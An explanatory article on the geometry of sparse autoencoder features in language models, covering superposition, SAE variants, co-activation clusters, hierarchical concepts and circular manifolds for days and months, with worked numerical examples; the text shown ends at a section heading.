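# The geometry of sparse autoencoder features and how features combine to produce model behaviour

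## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what is its geometry?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the numbers at one point in a language model's computation and rebuilds them as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. These parts are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of words that begin with "w", in the small model Pythia-70M, and the Golden Gate Bridge, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model's output shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

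Each feature has a direction and a strength. A set of features has a geometry because their directions form angles with one another and their strengths vary together or separately. Researchers disagree about how much this geometry reveals about how the model works, partly because they use one word for several different things.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

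x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) named this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus every update so far (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. In the models used in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a residual-stream activation has 2,304 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

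Researchers look for meaningful directions in the residual stream, which need not line up with the coordinate axes. There is little reason to expect each of the 2,304 numbers to have a meaning of its own. Mixing the coordinates with an invertible matrix, then undoing the mixing in the weights that come next, can change every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

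The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of directions, each standing for a concept and scaled by how strongly the concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes this sum as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction for concept i and xᵢ is its strength. The hypothesis requires only the step from strengths to activation to be linear. The strengths themselves can depend on the input in complicated, nonlinear ways, as the strength of a sarcasm concept might depend on the words in a sentence.

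Whether it holds also depends on how we define the concepts. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which try to recover a property from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, found the colour of a piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers used the same model and board but probed for "my piece or yours" instead of "black or white", accuracy reached 99%.

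The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that every concept is a single direction. It already has counterexamples, including days and months, which lie on circles. The weak form says only that some concepts are directions, and Lee and colleagues note that it is hard to see what could refute this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) instead distinguishes four things "linear" may mean: that a constant offset separates pairs of words, that a probe can read off a property, that an activation is a sum of scaled directions, or that a concept occupies a flat subspace, possibly of several dimensions. Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. SAEs assume the third.

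Such a sum can contain more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three concepts can fit in two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Here the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Concepts 2 and 3 are absent but have nonzero readings because their directions aren't perpendicular to the first, an effect called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference in this case and gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

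If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which pick out the right concepts but at half their strength. If all three concepts are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so the original strengths cannot be recovered. The packing therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

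Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn arrangements of this kind on their own. They trained a tiny network to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more concepts, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

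In most of those experiments, the concepts were artificial and occurred independently, so interference was mainly noise for the ReLU to remove. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding function words such as prepositions. Real words tend to occur with related words, so interference between them can help. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", usually correctly. Networks with few dimensions, or trained with a penalty on large weights, place related words close together, which produces this useful interference.

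### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one would like to have the list. An SAE estimates it from activations alone, in two steps:

z = ReLU(xW + b)

x̂ = zD

Here x is an activation, written as a row of numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a constant for each feature, b, and zeroes whatever is negative. The result z holds one strength per feature. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's row of D, its decoder direction, and adds the results up to get x̂, the reconstruction. (Most versions also add a constant vector to x̂, which changes nothing in what follows.) Training adjusts W, b and D over a great many activations, while the language model itself stays as it was, to reduce

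loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) grows as more features activate or as they activate more strongly, and λ sets the weight of S(z).

A small case, with three features in two dimensions, can be worked by hand. Let the decoder directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, −1), let the columns of W be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1), and let b be zero. Feed in the activation x = (2.2, 1.6). The encoder computes

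- feature 1: 2.2 × 1 − 1.6 × 0.75 = 1
- feature 2: 1.6 × 1.25 = 2
- feature 3: −1.6, which the ReLU turns into 0

Two features are active, and the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The reconstruction is exact.

Feature 1 has the encoder column (1, −0.75) and the decoder direction (1, 0). The two must differ because feature 2 also points partly along (1, 0), and the encoder has to subtract that share. In the literature on geometry, "the direction of a feature" nearly always means the decoder direction, which writes the feature, rather than the encoder column, which detects it.

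In the same example, the simplest penalty, the L1 norm (the sum of the strengths), favours a wrong reconstruction over the exact one. With λ = 0.3, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Lowering every entry of b to −0.1 changes the strengths to 0.9, 1.9 and 0. The reconstruction becomes (2.04, 1.52), with a squared error of 0.032, but the loss falls to 0.032 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.872. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives this shrinkage of the strengths as a reason to abandon the L1 penalty. It also notes that training could halve all the strengths and double the length of all the decoder directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder direction at 1.

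What researchers want to keep small is the number of active features, L0. It changes in jumps, though, and so gives ordinary gradient training nothing to follow. The main versions of the SAE are different ways round this:

- **L1** penalises the sum of the strengths as a stand-in for their number, and accepts the shrinkage.
- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted to language models, keeps the k largest strengths for each token and zeroes the rest.
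- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so that one token may use a single feature and another more than 80.
- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes strengths below it and leaves the others alone, with a penalty on L0 itself and an approximate gradient.
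- **Matryoshka** SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, take their sparsity from one of the other rules and add a demand that the first few features rebuild the activation on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on.

The Matryoshka design is a response to an effect of sparsity in larger SAEs, where a general feature can stop responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. In a model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature SAE had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate Lily feature covered that case and activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two. An SAE feature is a hidden unit that helped lower the training loss. The loss doesn't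 measure whether features match concepts, so that has to be checked afterwards.

SAEs can be very large. The ones in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* have 16,384 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Even so, when they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

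### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point. A transcoder has the same form and a different target: it receives the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, which makes it a sparse substitute for a step of the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to trace influence between layers. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one, before the later feature's own ReLU, is

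(strength of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, and only the strength varies from text to text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders of this kind, each with 163,840 features, on the Qwen-3 models. A cross-layer transcoder also receives one layer's MLP input, but it predicts contributions to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

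A crosscoder spans several layers. In the basic design, introduced by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, each feature has one strength, computed from all the layers together, and a separate decoder direction for each layer. This is meant to avoid counting a concept ten times because it persists through ten layers. The directions changed considerably from layer to layer, even where the feature stayed strong, so a feature's direction has to be specified for a particular layer. Later results make it less clear how well crosscoders work. *fmxcoders* tested which layers drive each feature's strength and found that in standard crosscoders only one or two do on average, although the decoder weights are spread evenly over many.

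### Three meanings of "feature geometry"

Some work on feature geometry is about how decoder directions are arranged, including which point the same way, which are orthogonal (at right angles) and whether they form clusters. One can measure this from the matrix D without running any text through the model. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Angles presuppose a way of measuring length, and Yao and colleagues warn that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't supply one. For an SAE, the squared error in the loss supplies it. The problem is worse in other parts of a transformer. Inside an attention head, one can stretch the queries and keys (the vectors that the head compares) in compensating ways that alter the angles almost at will but leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

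Other work is about the shape that activations trace as a concept varies. For example, one can collect activations for sentences that differ only in the temperature they mention and see whether the points fall along a line, a curve or a surface. This doesn't require an SAE. The shape is a property of the model, though it also depends on the layer and the sentences chosen.

Features co-activate when they are active on the same inputs. Measuring co-activation requires the SAE and a body of text, and the result can vary with the text chosen.

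The similarity between two features' directions doesn't determine how often the features are active together. Suppose an SAE has a feature for French text with direction (1, 0) and a feature for contracts with direction (0, 1), and that all the French text in the corpus consists of contracts and all the contracts are in French. The two features are then active on exactly the same tokens, with strengths of perhaps 3 and 2 on one token and 1 and 4 on another, although the cosine similarity of their directions is 0. Conversely, features for Monday and Tuesday might have a cosine similarity of 0.62 but never be active together, if each responds only to the name of its own day.

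There is also no general rule for predicting features' directions from how often they activate together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, concepts that occurred together got orthogonal directions when there was room, and directions side by side when there wasn't. In the setting of Prieto and colleagues, which used real words and had little room, words that occurred together ended up close together.

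### Manifolds, with the days of the week as the example

A manifold is a space that looks flat close up around any point, as a circle looks like a line and the surface of a globe looks like a plane. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which the value of a concept changes continuously. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains it.

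If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, they are about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). One number, the angle, locates a day, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The smallest flat space that contains the circle is a plane, so the ambient dimension is 2. The plane may sit inside an activation space of thousands of dimensions, and people sometimes use "ambient" for that larger space, but the concept takes up only 2 directions in it.

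A single direction loses part of this circular arrangement. Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on the horizontal axis, and although another axis would separate them, no single axis preserves the cyclic order. Moving to the next day is a rotation of the plane, so the offset varies. It is (−0.38, 0.78) from Monday to Tuesday and (−0.84, 0.19) from Tuesday to Wednesday. Yao and colleagues can therefore call a circular concept compatible with linearity, in the sense that it lies in a two-dimensional subspace, while others cite the same circle against the linear representation hypothesis, in the sense that each concept has one direction.

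Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, express both views in one formula. They write an activation as f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …, where each mᵢ is a point on the manifold for one concept and fᵢ places that manifold in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, a straight line from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They reserve judgement on whether real models fit the formula, and they call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". The seven weekdays, for example, form seven clusters of points, and the curve between them is an inference. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved activations gradually from the centre of one cluster to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly, which makes the inference more plausible.

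An SAE can only use straight directions, so it may cover a curve with several features, each responding to a different part. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature curve.

### Why a linear decoder does not make effects linear

The decoder is linear in the feature strengths, so doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution to x̂, and the contributions of different features add. Their effects on the model's output need not add, because x̂ still has to pass through the remaining layers, which contain many nonlinear steps. Suppose that a neuron in a later MLP computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p and q are the strengths of two features. Either feature alone, at strength 1, gives 0, but both together give 0.5, so the neuron's response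 to the pair is not the sum of its responses to each feature. A third feature that lowered the neuron's input by 1 would bring the response back to 0. This is why Dunefsky and colleagues found that the influence of an SAE feature through an ordinary MLP has to be recalculated for each input.

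## How are feature directions arranged in activation space?

Decoder directions usually have length 1, so they form a cloud of points on a sphere. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, has activations with 2,304 dimensions. If the points were scattered at random in that space, the cosine similarity between two directions would typically have a magnitude of about 0.02 (1/√2304), and nearly every pair would be close to orthogonal. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for non-random structure in this model at three scales: a few directions, groups of hundreds or thousands, and the whole cloud.

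### Parallelograms

In older word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four vectors form an approximate parallelogram. Adding this shared step to the vector for a male word gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. If the two steps point the same way but differ in length, the shape is a trapezoid.

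Li and colleagues searched for such shapes by subtracting the vectors in every pair and grouping the differences with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. Any two differences in the same group should be parallel sides of a parallelogram, or of a trapezoid if all the differences are first scaled to the same length. The search "found mostly noise" among SAE decoder directions.

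They looked for the reason in the model's own activations at early layers, where many SAE features respond to a single token. They used pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. The parallelograms were poor here too, and the main axis along which the differences varied tracked word length. For example, "Austria" has 7 letters and "Vienna" has 6, while "Switzerland" has 11 and "Bern" has 4. Suppose the step from country to capital is 2 along one axis, and a second axis represents length. The two steps are identical without the length axis, but with it they are (2, −1) and (2, −7), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.68.

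Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the axes along which groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. This greatly improved the parallelograms and trapezoids. But LDA must be given the pairs that share a relation, and with thousands of dimensions available, it can make even arbitrary groups look tightly clustered. The improvement would be stronger evidence if it held for pairs left out of the fitting. It was also found in activations rather than SAE features, so the case for parallelograms among the features themselves remains weak.

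### Clusters of features that occur together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. Neither implies the other, as the example of French contracts showed. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream at layer 12, with an average of 41 features active per token, and first grouped the features without looking at their directions:

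1. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through the model. They used up to 1,024 tokens of each and cut these into blocks of 256.
2. For each block, they recorded which features reached a strength above 1. Two features co-occurred if both were on the list for the same block.
3. For each pair of features, they turned the counts into a score for how closely the two go together.
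4. They applied spectral clustering, which treats features as points in a network, with the scores as links, and cuts the network where the links are weak. They called the resulting clusters "lobes".

They compared five scores, and the phi coefficient gave the closest match with the directions. It is

φ = (both × neither − only first × only second) / √(first × not first × second × not second)

where each term is a number of blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks, that each feature is active in 100 of them, and that they share 60. Then φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000 = 0.56. If they shared 10, as they would by chance, φ would be 0. A simpler score, the fraction of blocks in which the features are both active or both inactive, would be 0.92 in the first case and still 0.82 in the second, because most blocks contain neither feature.

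When the features were divided into two lobes, one lobe was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then tested in two ways whether a feature's decoder direction is related to its lobe. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured the adjusted mutual information between the old and new clusters, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they are identical. Second, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held out. As baselines, they shuffled the cluster labels in the first test and used random directions in the second. The real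 scores were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines, respectively.

These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from zero. Two features can also co-occur in a block of 256 tokens without ever being active on the same token. The result is therefore mainly evidence that features for the same kind of document tend to point in related directions. In a separate comparison, the link between similar directions and co-occurrence was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

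Much smaller clusters exist too. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports groups of related decoder directions in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, the groups consist of directions linked by cosine similarities of at least 0.5. For each group with more than three members, the paper counts how many principal axes (the perpendicular axes along which points vary most) are needed to capture 80% of the variance. The median group had 2.18 times as many members as axes in GPT-2, and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B. The paper takes this as a sign that several features share a low-dimensional structure. But five or six mutually orthogonal directions, which share nothing, need four axes to reach 80%, which gives ratios of 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 figure is well above this range, while the Mistral-7B figure is only a little above it.

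### The shape of the whole cloud

One can describe the overall shape of the cloud of SAE features by its principal axes and the variance along each, called an eigenvalue. If the cloud spread equally in all directions, the eigenvalues would be nearly equal. Li and colleagues found that they fall off approximately as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k raised to a negative power. Over the 100 largest, the power was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The hundredth axis therefore has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12, and roughly a third at the early and late layers.

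They suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but this is only a guess at the cause. The eigenvalues of the activations themselves fall off much more slowly than those of the features. Their other layer-by-layer measure, "clustering entropy", is hard to interpret because they define it to rise as the cloud becomes more clustered, then report that it is lower in the middle layers and conclude that those layers are especially clustered.

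Gao and colleagues found a coarser division in their 2024 work on large SAEs. They compared features by how each one's encoder vector spreads over the principal axes of the whole encoder matrix. About a quarter of the features lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and the rest lay mostly in the remaining dimensions, although the boundary was fuzzy. Features in the smaller group each responded to fewer than 100 different tokens, while some in the larger group responded to as many as 1,000, by a count that gives less weight to tokens that activate the feature weakly. The model may therefore keep information about particular tokens partly separate from information that depends more on context.

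*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that activations cluster tightly around one mean direction in every model and layer tested, and that encoder vectors are nearly orthogonal to this mean. An encoder vector that pointed along the mean would produce a high value on almost every token, so its feature could hardly be sparse. The eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix don't reveal this clustering, because the mean is subtracted before the covariance is computed.

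Directions that researchers construct by hand are not evenly spread either. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions in each of two Llama models, for contrasts such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Each direction was the average difference in activations across ten pairs of opposites. The first three principal axes held over 45% of the directions' variance in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with the roughly 9% expected if the directions had been orthogonal. When two contrasts had similar directions, survey respondents also tended to rate words similarly on both.

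### Categories and hierarchies

A more specific prediction concerns pairs of concepts where one contains the other, as "animal" contains "mammal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) studied these with unembedding vectors instead of SAE features. A language model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation is the token's score as a candidate for the next token. The paper starts from the requirement that moving along a concept's direction should make words for that concept more likely without affecting unrelated concepts. A change from "bird" to "mammal", for example, should not alter the probability that the next word names an animal.

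The step from "animal" to "mammal" should therefore be orthogonal to the vector for "animal". For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1), then the step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0) and the step from "bird" to "mammal" is (0, 1, −1). Both steps are orthogonal to "animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are not orthogonal to each other; they have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both contain the part for "animal". A whole category, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, forms a polytope (a solid with flat sides) with one corner for each member.

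Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma and Llama 3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". They found approximately the predicted pattern. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, and then measured the angles.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening and high dimension would produce this pattern for almost any categories. The pattern appeared for "joy" and "sadness", which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and for made-up categories such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". It even appeared when random vectors replaced the trained unembeddings.

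In the simplest case, a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, and whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal to each other. Suppose there are six such tokens, and the first three form an arbitrary group whose vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the group's vector from its first member's gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product with the group's vector is 0, regardless of what the tokens mean. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately, but random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's, are nearly orthogonal anyway. Random points also form polytopes easily, since a random point in such a space is very unlikely to fall inside the solid formed by a few others.

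Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the orthogonality test in Gemma 2B and added a control in which they gave each concept the wrong parent. The cosines were close to zero for true parents and well away from zero for wrong ones. This control doesn't answer the objection, because nonsense categories would pass it too. If a concept w and an unrelated parent p are orthogonal and both have length 1, the cosine similarity between w − p and p is −0.71, whatever w and p represent.

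Their main test is more informative. It starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often than distant ones. For organisms, their measure of co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step through the tree. They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in a regular tree and falls as distance grows, the principal axes of the resulting word vectors separate large branches first. For example, among the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", siblings might be two steps apart and the plants four steps from the animals. On their fitted curve, the axis that separates plants from animals then has an eigenvalue of about 2.1, and the axis that separates "flower" from "tree" has one of 1.8. The first is larger because co-occurrence between siblings adds to it but subtracts from the second.

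Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec, a word-embedding method that learns from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, across many small trees of 15 words. The match was much closer than with shuffled words, and it also held without whitening. High dimension alone doesn't predict that plants separate from animals before flowers separate from trees. So the hierarchy is probably real, but it could come from ordinary word statistics without serving any special purpose in the model.

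### Can superposition explain the arrangement?

Superposition explains how a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but it explains little about where each direction should go. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, published by Apollo Research in 2024, bases its argument on this gap. Suppose an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly and every feature had an accurate description. Suppose someone received those descriptions and was told that each activation is a sum of a few features, and that any nearly orthogonal set of directions would do. If this were a full explanation, they could build an equivalent activation space by placing the features at random. According to Apollo Research, the replica would lose information that the model probably uses. Providing the decoder matrix as well would fix the replica but add no explanation, since nobody understands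 the matrix.

The post's main example is that days and months lie on circles in their calendar order, which superposition does not explain. The post also cites the elaborate neighbourhoods in two-dimensional pictures of SAE features, and the tendency of a feature in a small SAE to split into several related ones in a larger SAE. It leaves open whether these patterns call for a separate explanation for each shape, an addition to superposition or a new theory. If a new theory is needed, SAE features might be like clusters of sentences in a space organised by meaning. A sentence about blue boats would sit near other sentences about boats and others about blue things, but the clusters would be a by-product of that organisation.

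The argument does consider a more sophisticated version of superposition, in which one also specifies how the features correlate. Prieto and colleagues have since tested how much of the arrangement correlations can account for, in a setting where they knew the true features. They turned each run of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each vocabulary word that appeared. A small network then had to compress the list, f, into m numbers and rebuild it:

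f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Each word's direction is one column of W, so the estimate for "Christmas" includes interference from all the other words present. Prieto and colleagues trained these networks on 1.6 million lists to minimise the squared error.

Such a network can deal with interference in two ways. It can keep each word's signal strong and use the ReLU and a negative b to remove the interference. Each direction then needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000, the number of words. Or it can keep only the m principal axes of the data, so that words that occur together share directions and reinforce one another. The squared lengths then add up to only m, which might be 200. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the second method, which pushes related words together.

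In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues had seen with independent concepts. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction of its own.

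With real words, the 200-dimensional network produced clusters for subjects such as sport. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added a weight penalty. In the 800-dimensional network, a purely linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, by a threshold that Prieto and colleagues chose, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. The network used both for "Beatles". It could barely reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

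The real months formed a circle too, because "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". This answers Apollo Research's best example, since the correlations already contain the calendar order. The same explanation also fits the lobes in Gemma-2-2b, where features for the same kind of document have related directions. But the network was very different from a language model, because its only task was to store words. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had already appeared, which is also a memory task.

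Correlations also fail to explain some arrangements. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, with each pair of cities appearing only once, so that no two cities were correlated. The cities' vectors nevertheless contained their coordinates, which the network needed for its task and which form a map when plotted. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 formed circles for a similar reason. Explaining such arrangements requires knowing what the model computes, as Apollo Research suspected.

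### What a two-dimensional picture can show

Much of the evidence for rich structure comes from UMAP plots. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close. If features about biology form a clump, many of them are probably neighbours in the full space. This makes a random arrangement unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the structure or whether the structure is a by-product of word statistics.

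The sizes of clumps and the distances between them are much less reliable. Twelve mutually orthogonal directions are all equally far apart, but only three points can be equally far apart on a plane, so any flat picture of the twelve will show differences that don't exist. The plot's settings also affect how it looks. Prieto and colleagues used 15 neighbours per point and a minimum spacing of 0.01, which is small enough to let clumps look very dense. The colours in their plots come from categories that Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed for the 4,000 most frequent words and the researchers corrected by hand.

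Words can cluster by subject even when the network has kept too little information to tell them from their neighbours, so a neat cluster does not show that the network represents its members accurately. When Prieto and colleagues plotted only words for which the network captured less than 30% of the variance, the words still clustered by subject. In the 200-dimensional network, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate areas within a larger region for science, although the network could only partially reconstruct many of the words there.

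## Which concepts lie on curves or surfaces, and why?

Prieto and colleagues found their circle of months in a small network that only had to store words. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already found such circles in language models and tested whether the models use them. They first had to define when a two-dimensional shape counts as one feature, because two unrelated features can also be plotted against each other.

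### When is a feature irreducible?

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes breaks it into simpler features in one of two ways. The feature is separable if the new coordinates are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. It is a mixture if its points fall into sets that don't overlap, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Breeds of dog might form a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift makes it separable or a mixture.

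A circle is not separable, because each coordinate carries information about the other. On a unit circle, if a point's horizontal coordinate is 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, but if the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one is 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each kind of reducibility:

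- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one learns about one coordinate from knowing the other, and it is 0 for independent coordinates.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. The band extends to a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line.

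Suppose half the points lie along an axis for French and half along an axis for German. A band around the French axis then holds 50% of the points, which suggests a mixture. If the points are instead the seven weekdays, evenly spaced around a circle, no such band holds more than two, or 29%. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and applied both measures to the results. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, which made the whole shape more like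 a cone.

Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two measures. Another way of combining them put the months 105th. The measures narrow the search, but a person still has to recognise the circles. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions or were missed by their method.

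### Numbers, rhymes and the night sky

Researchers have since reported many more curves and surfaces. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists colours on smooth surfaces in image models, the tree of life in a model of genomes, and a rhyme curve in a language model. The rhyme curve runs from words that rhyme with "-ore", such as "door", through "car" to "wire".

Whole numbers lie on a more complicated shape, a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, in three mid-sized language models, according to the summary in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026). The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10 but have different positions on the circle with period 100.

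Language models can also represent positions in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested open models with roughly 100 billion parameters. In all but one, they could fit a map from the residual stream to the celestial sphere that estimated an object's position, even for objects left out of the fitting. The median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. They describe this representation as the first known irreducible feature that is both curved and high-dimensional.

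### Why the months form a circle

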